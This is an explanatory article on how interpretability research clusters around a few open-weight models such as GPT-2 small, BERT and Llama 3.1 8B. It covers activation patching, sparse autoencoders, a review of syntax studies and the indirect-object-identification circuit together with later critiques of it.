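# Why interpretability research concentrates on a few open models, and what that does to its conclusions

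## Why researchers need open models, and what the streetlight effect is

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for the internal parts that produce a particular behaviour and test them by changing them. Language models are networks that predict the next word of a text, and they underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of the interpretability work on them uses a few models, namely GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, Google's Gemma 2, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. All of these are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and read or change what happens inside them. They are also default models, which researchers pick because other researchers already use them and the software supports them.

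### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every list twice, once through its attention heads and once through its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a head as reading the lists at the current and earlier positions, weighting them, and writing a mixture into the current one. Information travels between tokens through the heads. The MLP processes each position separately, and researchers often credit it with supplying stored facts. In "The Colosseum is in", very roughly, an MLP may supply the link between the Colosseum and Rome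 while a head carries it to the last word, where the model predicts what comes next.

The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. The running total at each position, which researchers call the residual stream, grows like this from one layer to the next:

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + output of the attention heads in layer ℓ + output of the MLP in layer ℓ

The model computes the scores for candidate next words from the last total, which is a sum, so a researcher can split the score for "Rome" into one contribution per head and one per MLP. A rescaling step called layer normalisation breaks the exact sum, so researchers usually treat the rescaling as constant for a given input. The split shows only direct contributions, so it understates the importance of heads that matter because later heads read their output. This is one reason researchers also intervene on models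 instead of just reading them.

Model architectures differ. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that Llama 3 uses a modified attention module and a gated MLP, and that DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which only some of many smaller networks run on a given token. So a result about "the MLPs" in GPT-2 small is about a somewhat different kind of component from its counterparts in these models.

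### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour. The best-known circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this with 26 attention heads, which they grouped into 7 classes. They judged the circuit by whether it behaves like the whole model (faithfulness), whether anything outside it matters (completeness) and whether anything inside it is unnecessary (minimality).

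The main way to find circuits is activation patching, which means replacing one activation with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, work through an example of factual recall. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value. If this raises the score for "Paris" relative to "Rome", the patched activation carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating this for every layer shows where that information sits.

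The prompt that produces the behaviour is called clean, and the altered one corrupted. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree. If the behaviour needs both of two components, restoring one alone has no effect, so the sufficiency test misses them. The necessity test misses them when either component is enough, because the other still works after one is broken. In the IOI circuit, for example, when researchers disable a head that copies the correct name, a backup head that had been idle starts copying it. Heimersheim and Nanda think the original head can usually still be detected, because backups compensate only in part (about 70% in one measurement they cite).

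A patching result also applies only to the prompts used to get it. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" shows which components handle the difference between Merkel and Biden. It misses components that make a country's name more likely for both prompts, however important they are.

### Sparse autoencoders

Engineers design a model's attention heads and neurons, but each one doesn't necessarily do a single job. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction rather than its own neuron.

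A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations at one place in one model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries should be zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues set out, training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

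loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, multiplied by a constant λ, so a higher λ makes the description sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. The penalty uses sizes instead of a count of active entries because a count gives the training procedure no useful gradient. But penalising size also penalises strong activations, which makes the autoencoder understate features that are clearly present, so later versions use learned thresholds or a fixed cap on the number of active entries instead. Each entry of z is a feature, and the full set of features is a dictionary. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. For example, a dictionary might rewrite the activation at "Colosseum" as a strong "famous building" feature plus a weaker "ancient Rome" feature, with thousands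 of others at zero.

All of this takes substantial resources. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes, and that a researcher needs a separate one for every layer. Models whose dictionaries someone else has already trained and released, such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, are therefore attractive subjects.

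### Why outsiders need the weights

Training a sparse autoencoder requires reading a model's activations, and patching requires overwriting them. A paid interface to a commercial model allows neither. It takes in text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely words. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes several levels of access. Black-box access lets a user send inputs and analyse outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. White-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and the freedom to train the model further. "De facto white-box" access falls between grey-box and white-box, because a user can run any computation on the model remotely but cannot copy its parameters. Commercial developers could in principle sell this kind of access, and it would be enough for nearly everything described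 above.

Mechanistic interpretability requires access to a model's internal states, such as its activations. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no closed model that provides these states, and they conclude that closed models cannot support mechanistic interpretability at all. They raise two further problems, which also affect purely behavioural studies. The first is that a closed model can change or be withdrawn. For example, a study of how ChatGPT drifted over time compared two versions of GPT-3.5, and neither is still available. The second is that customers use the model through a product that adds hidden instructions, filters and perhaps web search, so an outsider cannot tell which part produced a given behaviour.

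Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open-weight models are sometimes enough for research. Researchers can use the weights to study what a finished model does with a prompt, but studying how a mechanism arose in training may also require the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Pythia is one of the few models released with them.

Developers can look inside their own closed models. OpenAI's researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, whose weights the company has never released. Sharkey and colleagues cite the result as a warning, because when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power. Nobody outside the company can rerun that test or try a better dictionary on the same model.

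The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most academic groups have. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) introduced a service that hosts large open-weight models and lets many users run experiments on their internals remotely. This makes large models easier to study, but only those whose developers have released the weights.

### Three places where the light can fall

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where looking is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke, dating to at least the 1920s, in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. The man eventually admits that he lost them in the park, but says he is searching here because this is where the light is. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan introduced the joke to social science methodology in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), as "the principle of the drunkard's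 search". Noam Chomsky has used it more forgivingly to describe science in general, since scientists can only look where they can see.

Unlike the drunk in the joke, who knows that his keys are in the park, interpretability researchers do not know whether the mechanisms of GPT-2 small differ from those of a large commercial model. If models trained on similar text develop similar internals, an open model is as good a place to look as any. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of this idea, in which different models arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the internal representations themselves converge. They find recurring patterns across models that support the weak form. The strong form has less evidence, and the similarity measures its supporters rely on have turned out to be fragile. Researchers therefore need to check case by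 case whether relying on open models distorts their conclusions.

The streetlight effect could do harm in three places, most obviously in the choice of models. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the vast majority of mechanistic work up to 2025 concerned three broad families: convolutional networks for images, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. They call it "a somewhat open question" how far the findings extend to other models. The language models that are easiest to study have downloadable weights, modest hardware needs and existing tools, and the systems most people use are not among them.

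The choice of behaviours is easier to overlook. A search for a circuit begins with a task the model can already perform, and small models perform few interesting ones, so the choice of model largely determines which questions researchers can ask. Researchers then favour the convenient tasks among those that remain. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives four reasons for studying IOI in GPT-2 small: the model gets some prompts right and some wrong (79.7% right in that study), the answer is a single token and so easy to score, the template varies in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare with. These are good reasons for one study, but when hundreds of studies follow them, research concentrates on the same tasks, because each new paper on a task makes it more convenient for the next. Sharkey and colleagues call this pattern "streetlight interpretability". They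 argue that tasks chosen for simplicity give a misleading impression of how hard it would be to explain an arbitrary task, and that attempts on less convenient behaviours have gone worse.

A tool can also limit which explanations researchers consider before they see any results. A sparse autoencoder describes activations as sums of a few directions whether or not the model works that way, and Barez and colleagues list a good deal of evidence that some representations are not linear in this sense. Sparse autoencoders also seem to miss real structure. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that much of what a dictionary (the set of directions an autoencoder learns) fails to reconstruct is predictable from the original activation, which would not be so if the error were only noise. They also report that dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests,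 while dictionaries trained on chat conversations had them. Someone who looked only at a dictionary trained on general text might have concluded that the model had no concept of refusal. Researchers do sometimes find mechanisms they did not anticipate. A small transformer trained on modular addition turned out to use Fourier transforms, a method nobody had understood beforehand, but that discovery took a tiny network and a great deal of manual work.

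It helps to separate the streetlight effects in the choice of model, behaviour and method, because correcting one may not correct the others. Retesting the IOI circuit in a larger model changes the model but keeps the behaviour and method, while training a better dictionary on GPT-2 small changes the method but keeps the model. If a finding holds in a second model, that doesn't show that it would hold in other models, for other behaviours or with other methods.

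Relying on a few default models raises two questions. The first is whether the choice of models changes which mechanisms researchers find, which they can answer directly by retesting each mechanism on other models. The second is how confident they can be in a general claim, such as that language models store facts in their MLPs, when the evidence comes from a handful of related models. This question stays open even if every retest so far has agreed, because a few models from a few developers are a small sample of all language models.

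## How concentrated the research is, measured on studies of BERT

Researchers have rarely counted how often each model appears in interpretability papers. One exception is *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), which reviews 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in transformer language models and codes more than 3,000 individual results from them. These articles study BERT, which Google released in 2018, more than any other model.

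BERT is a bidirectional model. Its developers hid some words in each training text and trained the network to guess them from the words on both sides. GPT-2 and nearly all current chatbots are causal models, which predict each word from the words before it. ("Causal" here refers to word order, not to causal experiments such as patching.) This difference affects which mechanisms a researcher can find. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an attention head in BERT can carry information from "are" back to "keys". A head in GPT-2 can only carry it forwards, from "keys" to the point where the model chooses between "is" and "are". So a study of BERT may correctly show that the network matches verbs to their subjects, but describe a route that a causal model cannot use.

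### How the reviewers counted

Graichen and colleagues searched Google Scholar in the summer of 2025, with a cut-off of 31 July. They also went through the 263 works cited by six earlier reviews, some of the works those cite, and most of the articles that cite the reviews. This produced 636 candidates. They dropped studies of other architectures, studies that ran no experiments on syntax, and blog posts and theses, which left 337. For each one they recorded 32 things, including the models, the languages, the grammatical phenomenon and the method. They filled in 28 of these by hand and used AI tools to help with the other four. They checked every entry for two of those four and a sample of 50 papers for the other two, where the entries were 97% and 93% accurate.

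The search may lean slightly towards older work because three of the six reviews date from 2022 or earlier, when most studies still used BERT-like models. Following citations forward should have partly corrected this.

### BERT's share

Graichen and colleagues merged different sizes of the same model and counted each model once per study, which gave 609 uses of 54 models. BERT accounts for 30% of those uses, or roughly 183, so more than half of the 337 articles must have studied it. BERT and its variants together account for 58%. The four most studied models, BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and the multilingual mBERT, account for 62%. These last two percentages largely count the same studies, because three of the four models are versions of BERT. The other 50 models average fewer than five studies each.

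Few articles compare bidirectional and causal models. Of all the articles, 59% use only bidirectional models, 28% use only causal ones, and 13% use both. English is even more dominant than BERT, since 91% of the articles test it and 69% test only English.

Graichen and colleagues think BERT probably became the usual choice because it was available early, performed well and suited many research questions. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. None of these advantages is a reason to expect other models to work the same way inside.

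BERT did not remain the default. The number of syntax papers peaked in 2022, and in later years most of them used causal models. The rise of chatbots, which are causal, was probably a major reason, and researchers could already download GPT-2, which is also causal. So a default model can be replaced within a few years, even after more than a hundred studies have built on it. Graichen and colleagues are optimistic about the change and describe a field moving towards a broader and more principled choice of models. However, their counts by model pool all the years, so we can't tell from them whether researchers who used causal models spread out or gathered around a new default.

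### Whether the choice of BERT changed the findings

Concentrating research on one model would do little harm if other models gave the same answers. The review provides a rough check using a benchmark called BLiMP. Each item is a pair of English sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Graichen and colleagues collected 134 average BLiMP scores and fitted a regression on model type and amount of training data. Causal models scored about 9 points lower than bidirectional models with the same amount of training data. BLiMP compares whole sentences, so BERT's access to the words after the critical one cannot fully explain the gap. Graichen and colleagues suggest that bidirectional training produces better representations of sentences.

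The evidence for this gap is weaker than it looks. In a second regression, on about 1,600 accuracy scores from outside the benchmark, the type of model made no clear difference. None of the studies that report BLiMP scores tested a bidirectional model with more than a billion parameters or more than 30 billion words and word pieces of training text, so we can't tell from them whether the advantage would hold at the size of current systems. Tests of large bidirectional models are missing partly because researchers moved to causal models by default at about the time models became large.

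Methods changed along with the models. Much of the BERT research used probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, although the model may not use it. An influential critique of probing appeared in 2022, and the number of probing studies on bidirectional models fell from 27 that year to 11 the next. There are almost no pure probing studies of causal models, which Graichen and colleagues suspect is a historical accident. Older findings on BERT and newer ones on causal models therefore differ in method as well as in the kind of model studied.

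This affects one of the better-known conclusions in the area, that syntactic information is strongest in a model's middle layers. The reviewers found 56 studies that report which layers probing worked best on, and the middle layers were the most common. Researchers rarely probed causal models, so the conclusion probably rests mostly on BERT and its relatives.

The syntax literature gives limited support to the usual argument for sharing a model, which is that it makes results easier to compare. Sharing a model helps only if researchers also ask similar questions of it in similar ways. Graichen and colleagues classed 140 of the articles as mechanistic, and 79% of those report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. But the articles use more than 80 different methods. The reviewers sorted them by method and phenomenon, found the groups too small and varied to combine, and recorded each article's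 own conclusion instead.

### Convenient kinds of grammar

The articles are also unevenly spread across topics. Most deal with formal syntax, such as parts of speech, subject-verb agreement, word order and the tree structure of sentences. These are relatively easy to study with existing language-processing tools, especially in English. Parts of speech, for example, are easy to turn into a classification task, and annotated text for them already exists. Far fewer articles look at phenomena where grammar and meaning interact, such as binding, the rules for whom "him" can refer to in "Carlos said that Lori helped him". 62% of the articles cover only one category of phenomenon.

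Models tend to do better on the popular phenomena. On BLiMP, the median score for every kind of agreement is above 85%, while binding, quantifiers and several other phenomena that involve meaning have medians below 75%. The pattern is less clear outside BLiMP, where models did better than average on parts of speech and agreement and worse on negation, but showed no clear difference on binding. The agreement scores are also less broad than they look, because 77% of them come from a single study.

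The choice of language has a similar effect. Graichen and colleagues sorted languages into levels by how much digital text and software exists for them, and accuracy rose by about 7 points with each level. Because English is at the top level, a literature that mostly tests agreement in English will probably make language models look better at grammar than a more even sample would. Graichen and colleagues write that the focus on one language and a few models "severely limits the robustness and generality of the conclusions".

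### Circuits and dictionaries

These numbers are weak evidence about recent research on circuits and sparse autoencoders. The review covers only syntax, so it leaves out the many circuit and dictionary-learning papers on facts, arithmetic or refusal. Only a few of the studies it includes are circuit papers, such as Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The review also mixes purely behavioural tests with studies of model internals. Its definition of "mechanistic" is wide enough to include almost any study of layers, neurons or training dynamics, and only 19% of the studies intervene on the model.

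No one seems to have published a count of circuit or dictionary papers by model, though much of the information for one exists. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and has an online register of them, with fields for the model, layer and dictionary. The survey sorts the studies by dictionary design, how researchers used the features, and language task, but gives no totals by model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) records the architecture and scale of the models in each work it reviews, so its data might also support a count.

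Lamsiyah and colleagues report that at least 64 of the 138 studies used or compared existing dictionaries and did not make building a new one their main contribution. Reusing a dictionary ties a researcher to the model it was trained on. A linguist in 2020 could have switched from BERT to a less popular model by downloading other weights, while a researcher who leaves Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 8B today may also have to train new dictionaries.

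In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues document six cases in detail. One uses synthetic data. The other five all use Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B or both, and one of these also uses GPT-2 small. The cases were picked to explain disagreements between studies, so they can't be used to estimate how common these models are, and the survey also covers experiments on Llama 2 and Qwen3.5. Still, the well-documented results that Lamsiyah and colleagues chose to compare came mainly from the default models.

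One of the six cases shows how the available dictionaries can shape a result. CLaS-Bench is a benchmark for steering, which here means changing a model's activations so that it answers in a chosen language. In the results that Lamsiyah and colleagues analyse, the benchmark's developers compared steering methods on one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta tuned to follow instructions, in 32 languages. They computed a direction for each language from the difference between average activations. Adding it directly to the activations scored 84.5 out of 100, while the same approach through a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. But the developers could test dictionaries at only five of the model's 32 layers, because only those layers had them, and the two methods used different layers and separately chosen settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that the direct method scored higher on this benchmark,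 but do not conclude that the dictionary was the reason.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the models used in scientific papers generally and finds that the share of papers using a single model family fell from 55.1% in 2023 to 35.7% in 2026. This trend may not hold in interpretability. Many of the papers that use several families were written to compare models, and sending the same prompts to another model takes little work, while repeating a circuit analysis on another model can take weeks. The study also defines families broadly, so a paper that uses both GPT-3 and GPT-4 counts as using one family.

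Sharkey and colleagues' statement that most mechanistic work covers three families also relies on broad categories. "GPT-style", for example, includes GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The statement is an expert judgement, not a count. It supports the claim that the field studies a narrow range of architectures, but we can't tell from it how much of the research uses any one of these models.

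*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones, since most were built to serve some research or commercial purpose. Even if researchers had divided their effort evenly among the 54 models in the syntax review, they would have studied only models that a small number of organisations decided to train and release. The paper names Pythia and OLMo 2 as resources that let individual researchers test at least some kinds of generalisation, but it does not ask every study to test every kind.

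Biologists also concentrate on a few species, such as fruit flies and mice, and do so deliberately. Sharkey and colleagues want interpretability to have an equivalent, because results on a shared subject are easier to check against each other and tools built for one study help with the next. They say a good subject should be open, take little compute to run, and resemble a wide range of other systems. Its developers should also have released the training data, a repeatable training process, and several copies trained from different seeds. In their view, the field has not agreed on such a model and has mostly worked with ones that meet only some of these criteria, such as GPT-2.

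## GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 models that OpenAI trained in 2019. OpenAI published it in February of that year and held the largest version back until November because it worried about misuse, so outside researchers had the small model first. It has about 124 million parameters. (OpenAI originally gave the number as 117 million, and some papers still repeat that.)

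GPT-2 small was far behind the best models by 2022, when Wang and colleagues published their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). But it was a real language model trained on ordinary web text, and a small team could study its internals in detail. Wang and colleagues wrote that earlier work had either explained simple behaviours in small models or sketched complicated behaviours in larger ones, and they presented the IOI study as a bridge between the two.

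### What a small model saves

The compute needed to search for a circuit depends on how many parts of the model there are to change and how much compute each run takes. Both are far lower for GPT-2 small than for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 8 billion |
| Layers × heads per layer | 12 × 12 | 32 × 32 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 |
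| Pairs of heads | 10,296 | 523,776 |
| Connections between components | 32,491 | 1,592,881 |
| Size of the weights | about 0.5 GB | about 16 GB |

Testing heads one at a time takes 144 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it misses heads that can stand in for each other. Finding those requires testing pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 51 times as many pairs as GPT-2 small. Each run there also takes about 65 times as much arithmetic, if arithmetic grows in proportion to parameters. A search over all pairs therefore takes roughly 3,300 times as much arithmetic in the larger model.

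Each connection in the table carries one component's output to a later component. A head has three inputs, and the table counts a connection to each separately. The query, from the current position, sets what the head looks for. The keys, from the current and earlier positions, set where it finds a match, and the values set what it copies from there. Many automatic search methods work through these connections, so they have about 49 times as many to search in Llama 3.1 8B as in GPT-2 small.

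Memory is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. GPT-2 small takes half a gigabyte at four bytes per parameter and runs on a laptop. Llama 3.1 8B takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which a good graphics card can now hold. A researcher can therefore run the larger model fairly easily, but searching it thoroughly still takes a lot of compute.

Computation can limit searches even in GPT-2 small. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) called the model's size ideal for low-level study, but they cut their test set from 10,000 prompts to 490 for the main search to save computation.

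### Software, tutorials and dictionaries

Researchers also needed a convenient way to access activations, and many use TransformerLens, a Python library that Neel Nanda started in 2022 under the name EasyTransformer. It loads an open-weight model, gives every internal activation a standard name, and lets the user attach a short function that reads or overwrites any of them. Wang and colleagues published their code in a version of this library. The library's introductory notebook uses GPT-2 small, and another notebook shows how to find the main IOI heads. Newcomers who follow these tutorials have therefore worked on this model and this task before they choose a project.

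TransformerLens supports many other models, but using it with GPT-2 small remains attractive. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, studied how the model processes sentiment and gave the library's standardised access to activations as a reason for the setup. Hanna and colleagues used a different library, from Redwood Research, the AI safety non-profit where most of the IOI team worked. Variengien co-wrote both their study and the IOI study, so use of the model spread through shared researchers as well as shared software.

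In early 2024 Joseph Bloom, who also worked on TransformerLens, released sparse autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small. OpenAI released its own set for GPT-2 small that June, but not the autoencoder it had trained on GPT-4. Anyone who wanted a ready-made autoencoder trained with OpenAI's method therefore had to work on GPT-2 small.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

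Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects, using only names that GPT-2 small treats as a single token. They scored the model by subtracting the logit (raw score) of the other name from that of the correct name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports a much lower accuracy of 79.7%, perhaps because that study used different prompts or a stricter definition of success.

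A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the model does roughly this, with its heads passing information along in stages. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the stages are as follows.

1. At "went", **previous token heads** record that the word before was "John".
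2. At the second "John", **duplicate token heads** look back to the first "John". **Induction heads** look at "went", using the record that the previous token heads left there. Both kinds of head write down where the first "John" was.
3. At the final "to", **S-inhibition heads** (S stands for the subject, John) read this information from the second "John". They write it into the queries of the name mover heads, which makes those heads avoid "John".
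4. **Name mover heads**, also at "to", then look mostly at "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction.

The sixth class, **negative name mover heads**, lowers the score of whichever name the heads attend to, including the correct answer. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedging saves the model from large penalties when it is wrong. The seventh class, **backup name mover heads**, takes over the copying if a researcher disables the usual name movers.

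Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. In ordinary activation patching, the replaced activation affects everything that comes after it, while in path patching it affects only the later components the researcher chooses. The replacement activations came from prompts with the same template but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no correct answer.

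Wang and colleagues first patched each head's direct path to the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (numbered from 0) clearly helped the correct name, and two in layers 10 and 11 clearly hurt it. The three helpful heads gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

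They then looked for heads that change the name movers' queries and found four, in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to "John". These heads could be passing on the repeated name or its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two with prompts in which one signal was right and the other was reversed. Both had an effect, but position had a larger one.

Wang and colleagues then altered only the position signal in the duplicate token and induction heads, which come one step before the S-inhibition heads. This lowered the score by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads had. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mainly pass on where the repeated name is, rather than which name it is. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences, but here they were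 doing a different job.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because a check failed. When they disabled all three name movers, the score dropped by only 5%. They repeated the search with the name movers disabled and picked the eight heads with the strongest direct effect. Only four behaved much like name movers, and another appeared to track the subjects of clauses.

The account almost completely leaves out the MLPs. Disabling any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them at once left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not work out why.

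### How they tested the circuit

To test whether the 26 heads are enough, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's activation with its average over the prompts that have three unrelated names. Averaging removes information that varies between prompts, such as which name is repeated, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that a name should come next. The score fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's score.

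A circuit can pass this test and still be missing parts. If the model contains two copies of a mechanism and either one is enough, a circuit with only one copy gets full marks. Their completeness test therefore compares the circuit C with the whole model M after removing the same set of heads K from both:

incompleteness = | score(C without K) − score(M without K) |

If the circuit contains everything that matters, removing any set K of its heads from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two with similar scores. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways. Random subsets gave small differences between the scores, and so did removing a whole class of heads at a time. The third and hardest test built K one head at a time, always adding the head that made the difference largest. The circuit failed this test,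 with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. The sets that produced these large differences mixed heads from several classes and were hard to interpret.

*Interpretability in the Wild* also tests a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. This circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did, but removing random subsets of its heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. So a circuit can match the model's score more closely and still be a worse explanation.

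Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict when the model would fail. If the model identifies the right answer by finding the name that is not repeated, then repeating both names should cause errors. To test this, they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" into prompts in which John and Mary go to a store and John then gives something away. The model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit.

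### The greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which valid endings are those above 32. On average, the model assigned valid endings a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

In the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to predict an end year later than the start year, seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the scores of later years. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received "01", the model kept 89.5% of its performance. No single neuron makes the comparison, but the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10's MLP together approximate it.

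The circuit also ran on prompts about prices, and on some prompts where it gave the wrong answer. For example, after "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model still preferred later years. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers. They could not say conclusively how the MLPs do the computation.

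### What other teams found when they checked

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call IOI the most studied circuit in a language model. They found that the 87% depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing activations at every position gave lower scores, as did using activations from a single other prompt instead of an average.

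The result also depends on whether percentages are calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the model's score difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and on the real data the other order gives substantially higher percentages. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Percentages varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few reaching tens of thousands, and were systematically higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

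Miller and colleagues mainly conclude that a circuit is only well defined together with the method that tests it. If a researcher replaces activations with zeros, the circuit has to include any components that signal an upcoming name. If the researcher uses averages from similar sentences instead, that signal is preserved and the circuit can leave those components out. Either method can be right, depending on the question the researcher wants to answer.

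*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses the indirect object identification (IOI) task to expose a flaw in a method that patches a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. The method uses an optimiser to find a direction whose replacement changes the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues applied it to an MLP layer in GPT-2 small and found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, even though the original circuit analysis had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task.

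To see why, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but later layers would respond if it changed. The optimiser picks the diagonal between them. Patching from A into B along this diagonal moves B from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active, so the output changes through a normally dormant route, although the model never uses that coordinate to tell the two prompts apart.

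Makelov and colleagues then searched in the residual stream, where the known circuit suggested the position signal should be. They found a direction that does carry it and confirmed its role with further experiments. They argue that a successful patch along a direction is not enough evidence that the model uses that direction, and that MLP layers are especially likely to produce the illusion.

Neither team removed a head from the original list, but their work changed how much trust to put in the 87% and in two widely used kinds of measurement. Both corrections depended on many people having worked on the same circuit. Miller and colleagues needed a published circuit specified precisely enough to retest in several ways, and Makelov and colleagues needed to know roughly what the right answer was to recognise a wrong one. The best argument for sharing GPT-2 small is that either flaw could easily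 have gone unnoticed for longer if every team had studied its own model.

### Known circuits as a test for new methods

Once researchers had worked out a few circuits by hand, developers could test new methods against them. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC, their 2023 method for finding circuits automatically, partly by whether it recovered these circuits, including IOI and greater-than. Having these circuits to test against keeps researchers on GPT-2 small even when cost is no longer the reason. A developer who moves to a newer model usually has no worked-out circuit for comparison and has to find another way to show that the method works.

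Such overlap scores can mislead. Miller and colleagues re-examined a test on tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had written from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. Three search methods seemed to recover it imperfectly. However, the reference circuit included a connection that matters only when the tester replaces activations with zeros, and the methods replaced them with activations from other prompts. When the reference matched the kind of replacement used, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. The IOI circuit is a weaker reference than a compiled program because its developers showed that it is incomplete. If a new method finds a real component that they missed, an overlap score counts it as an error.

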